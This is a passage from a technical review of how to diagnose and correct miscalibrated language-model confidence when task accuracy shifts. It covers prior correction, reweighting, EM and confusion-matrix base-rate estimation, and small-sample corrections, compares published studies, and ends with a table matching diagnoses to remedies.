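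The predictor was overconfident on average on new agents, both when it predicted success and when it predicted failure. Cao then applied prior correction using each new agent's true success rate, which a real user would not know. This reduced the average gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure predictions, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success predictions.

Cao's counts suggest that the second figure comes almost entirely from one agent, which makes it weaker evidence for a base-rate effect than it appears. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on all its test runs, so all 25 failure calls about it were wrong, with a gap of 0.958. Its base rate of 1 makes the correction infinite, which sets the confidence in failure to 0 and closes the gap automatically. Those calls were 7 percent of the 357 failure calls but contributed 63 percent of the total gap. Without them, the average gap before correction was about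 0.042.

The correction also left large gaps for individual agents.

| Agent and type of call | Calls | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, success | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| claude-4.5-opus-high, failure | 61 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| claude-opus-4.6, failure | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The changes are small partly because a shift in log-odds barely moves a confidence near 1. For example, if the base rate fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the correction would only lower a confidence of 0.966 to 0.948. An audit restricted to very confident predictions is therefore a weak test of prior correction.

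Cao also checked whether the gaps depended on which agents the predictor was trained on by retraining it nine more times, each time leaving out gpt-5-mini and one other agent. The corrected gap for gpt-5-mini had the same sign every time, with a median of 0.138. Something about gpt-5-mini's runs, other than its success rate, seems to skew the predictor's estimates. Cao makes no claim about what it is, because the study did not vary any possible cause.

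### Reweighting the test answers

Instead of correcting the confidences, a researcher can reweight the test answers until they have the training accuracy. If accuracy is a_test on the test set and was a_train in training, each answer gets the weight

right answer: a_train / a_test

wrong answer: (1 − a_train) / (1 − a_test)

The researcher then computes calibration error using weighted averages in each bin. If the error disappears, the researcher can reasonably conclude that the accuracy shift caused it.

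These weights come from accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which Yang and colleagues proposed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* for comparing two models on one dataset. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered 71.7 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 41.4 percent. Their written confidence had calibration errors of 0.206 and 0.328, so the larger model looked better calibrated. Weighting each of the larger model's right answers by 0.58 and each wrong answer by 2.07 lowers its accuracy to match the smaller model's. This raises the larger model's calibration error to 0.400 and reverses the ranking.

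ACE includes two other comparisons. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the other has both models judge the same pool of answers. Yang and colleagues tested 120 cases, comparing pairs of models on five datasets with three ways of obtaining confidence. In 72 percent of the cases, at least one of ACE's three comparisons reversed the models' ranking by calibration error. The figure was 26 percent when they counted only cases in which both the original difference and the reversed one were clearly different from zero.

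But weighting by outcome directly changes the share of answers that are right at a given confidence, which is what calibration measures. In the two-family example, the weights lower the test accuracy from 0.66 to the training accuracy of 0.17.

| Predictor | Test error, unweighted | Weighted by outcome | Weighted by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family predictor | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Length predictor | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0 |
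| Constant baseline | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The family predictor is perfectly calibrated on both datasets, but weighting by outcome makes it look badly overconfident because the weights multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every confidence level. Weighting by outcome is prior correction in reverse and relies on the same assumption of a strict label shift, which Yang and colleagues state as a condition of their method.

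Likewise, ACE's reversals do not prove that the less accurate model is better calibrated on the questions people actually ask.

Weighting by family avoids the problem. In the example, each test question from A gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 and each question from B a weight of 0.1 / 0.8, which restores the training mix without using the outcomes of individual answers. This removes the length predictor's error and leaves the family predictor calibrated. If calibration error remained after this weighting, it would have to come from something other than the mix.

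When the test families are new, the researcher can match them to training families of similar accuracy, estimated from separate questions. If the model is still miscalibrated on the matched families, the accuracy shift cannot explain that miscalibration. This works only if the training and test families overlap in accuracy. Multi-answer has just 16 families, so few would match the hardest arithmetic families.

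### Small samples, bins and extreme base rates

Calibration error cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, with confidences spread evenly over ten bins of 20, its measured calibration error will average about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it will average about 0.02. Comparing a large training set with a small test set can therefore show a false loss of calibration, so researchers should draw equal numbers of answers from both. The signed gap does not have this bias, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel on average.

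The position of the bins also matters because language models often state their confidence in round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 61.1 percent of the confidences stated by reasoning models were multiples of 5 percent, and described this as low compared with other models. If two bins meet at 90 percent, a tiny change in the boundary can move every answer with exactly that confidence from one bin to the other. Giving each common value its own bin prevents this.

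Weighting makes a sample less informative. After weighting by outcome, the 1,000 test answers in the two-family example are about as informative as 480 unweighted ones, because the 340 wrong answers make up 83 percent of the total weight. In most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the effective sample size was around 90 percent of the actual size, but in the worst it was 14 percent.

Bootstrapping, or resampling the questions many times, shows how stable a result is. Yang and colleagues found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons, counting both calibration error and Brier score, but only 122 of those reversals persisted in at least 95 percent of the resamples. When several answers belong to the same task, the researcher should resample whole tasks, as Cao did.

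Fitted corrections need examples of both outcomes. For XED, Öhman and Koufakou found that about 50 randomly chosen labels worked nearly as well as the full set. GoEmotions needed more, because small samples often contained no example of a rare emotion. When they made sure that each sample included both outcomes, 25 labels were almost enough. The same problem arises when language models are tested on very easy or very hard tasks. If a model gets 2 percent of questions right, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing no right answers.

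At a base rate of exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite and prior correction fails, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. A common remedy is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one to the counts, so that 20 right answers out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. Stated confidences of 0 and 100 percent also need adjusting, for example to 1 and 99 percent. If the conclusion depends on the size of these adjustments, it is better to leave out the extreme cases.

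### Retraining on different accuracy distributions

To establish whether the accuracy shift causes miscalibration, researchers have to change only the accuracy distribution of the training set. The CalibratedMath suite, which Lin and colleagues used for GPT-3, suits this experiment because a program can generate as many questions of each type as needed. Its questions cover addition, subtraction and a reworded version of each ("What is 10 more than 23,298?"), with 24 levels apiece, for a total of 96 families.

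1. Measure the model's accuracy on each family, using questions that will not appear in training.
2. Within each of the four tasks, divide the levels into the 12 hardest and the 12 easiest.
3. Build a mostly hard training set with 180 questions from each hard family and 20 from each easy one, and a mostly easy set with these numbers reversed. Both contain 9,600 questions from the same 96 families.
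4. Fine-tune several copies of the model on each set, with the same settings and the same number of steps.
5. Have every copy give its confidence in the same fixed answers, taken from new questions in the 96 families and from Multi-answer.

If the model gets 5 percent of the hard questions and 45 percent of the easy ones right, the base rates of the two training sets are 9 and 41 percent. The effect of the accuracy distribution is then

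effect = (mean confidence after mostly easy training − mean confidence after mostly hard training) / (0.41 − 0.09)

An effect of 0 would mean the training base rate made no difference, as with the family predictor. The constant baseline would have an effect of 1. The length predictor, trained on the two versions of the two-family dataset and tested on the mostly-B version, has an effect of 0.83. All the copies are tested on the same answers, so a difference between them can't come from the test's difficulty or content.

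Including some questions from every family in both sets means no confidence value is completely absent. But the rare families could still be too rare. If training stopped after 2,700 examples, as it did for GPT-3, the model would see only about six from each rare family.

The mostly easy set would still contain shorter numbers. Researchers could remove this difference too by keeping the questions the same and changing the answers. They would sample many answers to each question, then build one training set from mostly right answers and another from mostly wrong ones. This works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It also produces something close to a strict label shift, so a positive result might not extend to a change in the mix of questions.

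A second pair of training sets, made from Multiply-divide families with accuracies matching the first pair's, would separate the effects of accuracy and content, which both changed in the GPT-3 swap. If the two models trained mostly on hard questions had similar confidence on Multi-answer, regardless of the type of arithmetic they were trained on, the accuracy distribution would be the main cause of their difference from the other two. If confidence depended on the type of arithmetic instead, the cause would be content. GPT-3 has high accuracy on few Multiply-divide families, so a newer model with a wider range of accuracies would be better for this test.

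### The closest published experiments

No published study seems to have run this experiment in full. In the closest study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained the small open-weight model Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Each training example contained the most common of the ten answers.

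Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. When this training failed, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on all 2,000 questions, and the most common answer was right for 55 percent of them. Cacioli tested both copies on the same 1,000 new trivia questions.

| | Before training | Trained on right answers only | Trained on all questions |
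|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |

The two trained copies had almost identical accuracy, so the test was equally hard for both. The copy trained on right answers was nearly always certain and must have been overconfident by more than 40 percentage points. The other copy gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent, in roughly equal numbers. About 22 percent of the answers given at 5 percent confidence were right, as were 77 percent of those given at 95 percent. This implies a signed gap near 0 but a calibration error of about 0.18.

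This is good evidence that the distribution of training targets can determine how confident a model is, but it does not isolate the effect of the base rate. The second training set was nearly twice as large and included harder questions, and the first had almost no low targets. Gemma was already near its maximum confidence before training, so the first set may simply have preserved that confidence. Cacioli also designed the second run after seeing the first one fail.

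It would be useful to add Cacioli's control run to the CalibratedMath experiment. The control used the same questions and targets as the main run but assigned the targets to questions at random, so the model could learn how common each confidence level was but not which questions it belonged to. Its AUROC was 0.501, close to chance. In a calibration experiment, the mean confidence of a model trained this way would show how far the distribution of targets alone can move confidence.

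Hager and colleagues came closer to holding the questions fixed by adding wrong answers to a training set of right answers to the same questions. They found that adding two wrong answers per right one greatly increased AUROC but lowered the model's accuracy. Each addition also enlarged the training set, from 100 examples to 200 and then 300 for the same 100 questions, so the share of right answers was not the only thing that changed.

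*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a swap of easy and hard questions in the data used to set a threshold for answering, rather than in the training data. When the threshold was set on hard questions, it was so strict that the system answered none of the easy ones. When it was set on easy questions, the system answered all the easy ones, with an average risk of only 0.008. The overly strict threshold is an error in the same direction as underconfidence after training on hard questions. But the experiment sorted questions into easy and hard by the same score that the threshold used, which made part of the outcome inevitable, as the paper acknowledges. A retraining experiment should therefore define difficulty by accuracy on separate questions rather than by the model's own confidence.

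## Corrections, and what each needs to know about the new tasks

Once a researcher has some idea of what caused the miscalibration, the choice of correction depends mostly on what data is available from the new tasks. If there is none, the researcher can only use training to prepare the model for a shift. Unlabelled questions allow several corrections, but each assumes something about the shift. A handful of labelled answers removes much of the need for such assumptions.

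### Training for an unknown mix

A developer who does not know which tasks a model will face can train its confidence on task families whose accuracies are spread evenly from low to high. In the two-family example, the model answered 10 percent of family A and 80 percent of family B correctly, and the length predictor could only distinguish short questions from long ones. Trained on equal numbers of A and B, the predictor would output 0.66 for short questions and 0.24 for long ones. Its calibration errors for each training mix are shown below.

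| Training mix | Error on the mostly-A set | Error on the mostly-B set |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent A | 0 | 0.41 |
| Half A, half B | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 80 percent B | 0.36 | 0 |

The even mix's worst error is less than half that of the other two, though it is not perfectly calibrated on either set. An even spread also ensures that the training targets include every confidence value, from low to high.

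Balancing right and wrong answers is a different operation and needs a correction afterwards. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 training answers from the mostly-A set, of which 170 are right, and discards wrong answers at random until only 170 wrong ones remain. This multiplies the odds of a right answer by 830/170, or about 4.9, for every kind of question. Even the family predictor, which a change of mix does not affect, learns to predict 0.35 for A and 0.95 for B instead of 0.1 and 0.8. Giving wrong answers less weight in the training loss has the same effect.

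Prior correction undoes this exactly, provided the developer uses the base rate from before the discarding (0.17) and not that of the test set. Saerens and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers often study equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such data gives probabilities suited to a population in which half of all patients are sick. In their test on diabetes records, where 20 percent of patients were actually sick, correcting for the difference raised the model's accuracy from 67.4 to 78.3 percent.

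Another way to vary the training data is to use answers from many models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether answers from eight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, were right. All eight answered the same MMLU questions, so the training data could include both right and wrong answers to one question. The approach makes sense only if a model has no special advantage in predicting whether its own answers are right, and Xiao and colleagues found little sign of one. When they trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right, the two did about equally well.

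The resulting predictor worked on models it was not trained on. Its calibration error was 0.017 on answers from Phi-3-mini and 0.029 on answers from Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.026 and 0.022 for predictors trained on those models.

The predictor did less well on a new dataset, TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its calibration error was 0.105, against 0.023 for the other predictor. Xiao and colleagues then used 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, to fit a smooth curve from old confidence to new, which cut the error to 0.031. Using a variety of models therefore greatly reduced the amount of data needed from the new task, but did not eliminate the need for it.

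### Estimating the new base rate without labels

Prior correction needs the new base rate, which a researcher without labels doesn't have. But under strict label shift, the confidences contain information about that rate, because a test set with more right answers will have more high confidences.

Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data. The missing data here are the correctness labels. The procedure alternates between two steps:

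1. Apply prior correction to every test confidence, using the current guess of the new base rate. The first guess is the training base rate.
2. Take the mean of the corrected confidences as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose half of the training answers were right, and the predictor gave confidence 0.8 to 80 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. It gave all other answers 0.2. The test set has 100 unlabelled answers, 68 with confidence 0.8 and 32 with 0.2.

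| Round | Guess of the base rate | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.861 | 0.279 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.893 | 0.342 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.716 | 0.910 | 0.387 | 0.743 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

After ten rounds the guess is within 0.01 of the limit, which is the base rate that makes the observed mix of confidences most likely. Here the fit is exact, since 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68.

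Saerens and colleagues assume that the shift is strictly a label shift, that the original confidences are reasonably accurate for the training data, and that the new dataset is large enough. In their artificial data, where the first assumption held by design, EM estimated a true share of 10 percent as 14.7 percent and a true share of 90 percent as 85.6 percent. Both estimates were too close to the training share of 50 percent, but correcting with them worked almost as well as correcting with the true shares.

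They also give a test of whether to correct. It takes the ratio of how likely the new confidences are under the estimated base rate to how likely they are under the training one. The result is significant at the 1 percent level if twice the logarithm of this ratio exceeds 6.6, and in the example it is 13.3. In the artificial data, the test was significant in every repetition in which the shares had changed and in no others. But it detects only a change in the distribution of confidences, which a new mix of questions can also cause.

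The confusion-matrix method gets the base rate in one step. The researcher counts an answer as "predicted right" if its confidence is above some cutoff, and measures on labelled training data how often this happens for right answers (t) and for wrong ones (f). If a share s of the test answers is predicted right, then

s = π × t + (1 − π) × f, so π = (s − f) / (t − f)

In the example, π = (0.68 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8, the same answer as EM. Lipton and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate converges to the true value even if the predictor is badly calibrated. They too assume strict label shift, and they also require that the training data contain both outcomes and that t differ from f. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" version that uses the probabilities instead of the cutoff.

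The estimate is very noisy when t and f are close. With 100 test answers and the values above, the standard error of π is about 8 percentage points. If t were 0.55 and f were 0.45, it would be about 50 points, making the estimate useless. This is a practical obstacle because many of the confidence predictors in the studies of unfamiliar tasks had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.65.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, go a step further and estimate the calibration error on the new data without labels. Under strict label shift, the accuracy of test answers with confidence c is

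P_test(right | c) = P_train(c | right) × π_test / P_test(c)

The first factor comes from labelled training data, the second from a base-rate estimate, and the denominator from the unlabelled answers. For a confidence of 0.8 in the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.68 = 0.941, again matching EM. LaSCal then picks the temperature that minimizes the estimated calibration error.

Popordanoska and colleagues found that LaSCal matched or beat other methods on image and text classification. They created the shifts by removing examples class by class, which guaranteed strict label shift. Temperature scaling also cannot move a confidence across 0.5. In the example, the temperature that minimises the squared calibration error is exactly 1, so LaSCal would leave the confidences unchanged, although they are off by 0.14 and 0.30. Its estimator would be more useful here for choosing an intercept.

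### When the assumption fails

All three methods can go badly wrong when the mix of questions changes. In the two-family example, 48 percent of the right answers and 21 percent of the wrong answers in the length predictor's training data were on short questions. In the test set, 68 percent of the questions are short. No base rate can produce that share, because even if every answer were right, only 48 percent should be on short questions. EM therefore estimates a base rate of 1 and raises every confidence to 1, although the model's accuracy is 0.66. It does the same to the family predictor, whose calibration error rises from 0 to 0.34.

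The confusion-matrix method estimates the base rate as (0.68 − 0.21) / (0.48 − 0.21), or about 174 percent, which is impossible. In a large sample, an estimate above 100 percent or below 0 shows that strict label shift does not hold. EM always returns an estimate between 0 and 100 percent, so the same problem can go unnoticed.

Milder violations do not always ruin the estimate. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM can compute, when a fraction of the test data comes from an entirely different source. He proves that the added error depends only on the size of that fraction, not on what those data look like. A few odd questions are therefore tolerable, but the result gives little reassurance when all the tasks are new.

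To correct for covariate shift, the researcher weights each labelled training answer by how much more common such questions are in the new data than in training, then recalibrates on the weighted answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that with exact weights this is equivalent to calibrating on labelled test data. The method also requires training questions that resemble all the new ones, because new tasks with no counterpart in training have no labelled answers to weight.

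Every method needs some assumptions. In the two indistinguishable worlds described earlier, where the accuracies are 1/4 and 3/4, any method is off by at least 1/4 in one of them, and outputting 1/2 limits the error to 1/4 in both. If the accuracies are 0 and 1, the best achievable worst-case error rises to 1/2. An assumption such as strict label shift helps by ruling out one of the worlds, but it does harm if it rules out the real one.

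A less familiar assumption is that two answers sampled from a model match about as often as its answers are right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They then fit isotonic regression to these records as if they were correctness labels. One match gives little information about a single question, but a few hundred questions together show how often answers at each confidence level repeat.

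Over 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, this method reduced the average calibration error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. A similar procedure that used true labels reduced it to 0.051. The two-sample records came from the same datasets as the test questions. When Zollo and colleagues collected them on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, the error rose from 0.101 to 0.140, so sampling answers on the new tasks is better. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as Qwen3.5-9B did on the held-out medical topics.

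### A few labelled answers

With labels from the new tasks, a researcher can fit the correction directly. Suppose a model gives 16 answers confidence 0.3 and 11 of them are right. The intercept that makes confidence match accuracy is

b = ln(11/5) − ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.79 + 0.85 = 1.64

which raises 0.3 to 0.69. Its standard error is about 0.54, so the corrected confidence could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86. That is imprecise, but the whole range is above 0.3. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error.

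Temperature scaling also has one parameter and is suited to confidence that is too extreme. If 16 answers have confidence 0.95 and 10 are right, the fitted temperature is ln(19) / ln(10/6), or 5.8. This lowers 0.95 to 0.63 and raises 0.05 to 0.38. Platt scaling can make either correction, but it requires fitting two parameters to the same few labels.

The most detailed comparison of these options is an audit by Afrin and Shihab of language models that judge other models' answers. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and wrote the probability that the candidate was correct. The 13 judges were eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation, code and trivia. Accuracy here means the share of candidate answers that were correct.

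A transfer consists of fitting a correction for one judge on one domain and testing it on another. With eight domains, each judge has 8 × 7 = 56 transfers. The eight smaller judges account for the 448 main transfers and the other five for 280. Repeating the smaller judges' transfers on answers from a second model added another 448, for a total of 1,176.

The accuracy gap between two domains poorly predicted the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 in the main transfers (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 on the second model's answers. Afrin and Shihab measured the gap and the outcome on separate answers. Had they used the same answers for both, the main correlation would have been 0.44, much of it an artefact of shared chance errors. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new domain predicted the later error better for both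 sets of answers.

These are the results of the corrections in the main transfers. A negative change is an improvement over the judge's original confidence.

| Correction | Data from the new domain | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain, then EM | 16 unlabelled confidences | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | None | −0.052 | 34% |
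| Temperature from one other domain | None | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from seven other domains | None | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labelled answers | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 labelled answers | −0.171 | 9% |

EM was the only correction that made the average worse, though its interval, from −0.050 to 0.088, includes zero. EM started from confidences that Platt scaling had already improved, so the EM step itself worsened the average by 0.075.

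Temperature scaling with 16 labels lowered the judges' mean Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving extreme confidences towards 0.5, and the judges' mean AUROC of 0.611 left little room for further improvement. A model that is underconfident on easy tasks would not benefit in the same way.

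Afrin and Shihab also built artificial shifts from the judges' records to check that each correction works when its assumption holds. The table gives mean Brier scores on the shifted data.

| Artificial shift | Platt scaling | Suitable correction, estimated | Same correction with the true shift known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls by 0.25 (strict label shift) | 0.233 | 0.214 (EM) | 0.173 |
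| Mix of confidences changes (covariate shift) | 0.324 | 0.256 (weighting) | 0.257 |
| Same confidences, opposite outcomes | 0.314 | 0.313 (weighting) | 0.314 |

EM helped under strict label shift, but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Weighting achieved all of the possible improvement under covariate shift. It made no difference on the real domains, because a simple classifier could tell the questions of any two domains apart almost perfectly, so there was no usable overlap between them.

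Afrin and Shihab infer from EM's failure that the real shifts were not strict label shifts. That is likely, given how much the domains differ in content, but the comparison does not prove it, because the sample sizes also differed. EM had only 16 confidences on the real domains, compared with 2,000 answers on the artificial test sets, and Saerens and colleagues require a large dataset.

All the real-domain results rest on small samples. Each domain had 40 questions, 24 of them for testing, and the 448 main transfers come from only eight domains and eight judges. Two small models wrote all the candidate answers. For summaries and TruthfulQA, the correctness labels came from word overlap, with a small model deciding unclear cases. The ranking of the corrections was still fairly stable. Over ten random splits of the questions, temperature scaling with 16 labels always came first or tied for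 first, with an improvement between 0.152 and 0.186.

The results favour labelled data even more for the stronger judges. A mistaken correction can do more harm when the original confidence is better. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made the Brier score worse by 0.018 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 labelled answers improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaling from another domain made the score worse by 0.052, and scaling on labelled answers improved it by 0.052.

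The labels are more useful for fixing a problem than for detecting one. Afrin and Shihab turned the accuracy gap into a formal test that flags a correction only when its calibration error must exceed 0.10. With 1,024 labels per domain, the test flagged 13 percent of the corrections whose error exceeded 0.10.

A better Brier score can also lead to worse decisions if the rules that use the confidence stay the same. In one analysis, a system accepted answers with confidence of at least 0.5. After Platt scaling fitted on the other domains, the share it accepted fell from 74 to 37 percent, and the average loss from its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

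### Feedback in the prompt

Labelled answers can also go into the prompt, leaving the model to adjust its own confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid a dollar for working code and charged a dollar for failure. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. Its earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, along with advice to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Each contract was equally likely to be one that every model in the study could solve or one that none could.

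Every model still overestimated its chances at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, which was the ideal rate. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. AUROC improved slightly for most other models and fell for some small ones.

By comparison, a researcher who saw a model succeed on four of eight contracts at a stated confidence of 0.8 would fit an intercept that lowered 0.8 to 0.5. The models that responded to feedback also lowered their confidence, but not by enough. As they declined more contracts, they got less feedback, because declined contracts had no outcome. Barkan and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task before estimating their chances, and models might adjust more with it on.

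Relevant examples may work better than recent ones. Xiao and colleagues put the five most similar past questions into the prompt, with their answers and whether each answer was right. When Qwen3-32B judged answers from Gemma3-27B, this reduced its calibration error from 0.166 to 0.119 and raised its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. Qwen3-8B barely improved with the same method. The examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the experiment does not show how well such examples would correct for a shift.

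### Choosing a correction

The signed gaps, fitted corrections and AUROC from the diagnostic steps indicate which of these remedies has a chance of working.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Needed from the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Known families in a new mix, and the predictor can identify the family | Calibrate within each family, with no overall correction | Nothing |
| Known families in a new mix, and the predictor cannot identify the family | Bayes' rule applied to the families | The new mix of families |
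| Someone selected or balanced the training answers by outcome | Prior correction | Nothing, if the original base rate is known |
| Strict label shift, with AUROC unchanged | Prior correction, with EM or the confusion matrix if the base rate is unknown | The base rate, or many unlabelled answers |
| Constant shift in log-odds that the base rates do not explain | Fitted intercept | A few dozen labelled answers |
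| Confidence too extreme in both directions | Temperature | About 16 labelled answers |
| Confidence responds too weakly to difficulty | Platt scaling | More labels than for temperature |
| High or low values missing from the training targets | Retraining on evenly spread accuracies | Nothing |
| Right and wrong answers no longer ranked apart | Training on the new tasks | A new labelled training set |

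An intercept fitted to labelled answers from the new tasks makes a separate prior correction unnecessary, because it already corrects any error that the base rates explain.
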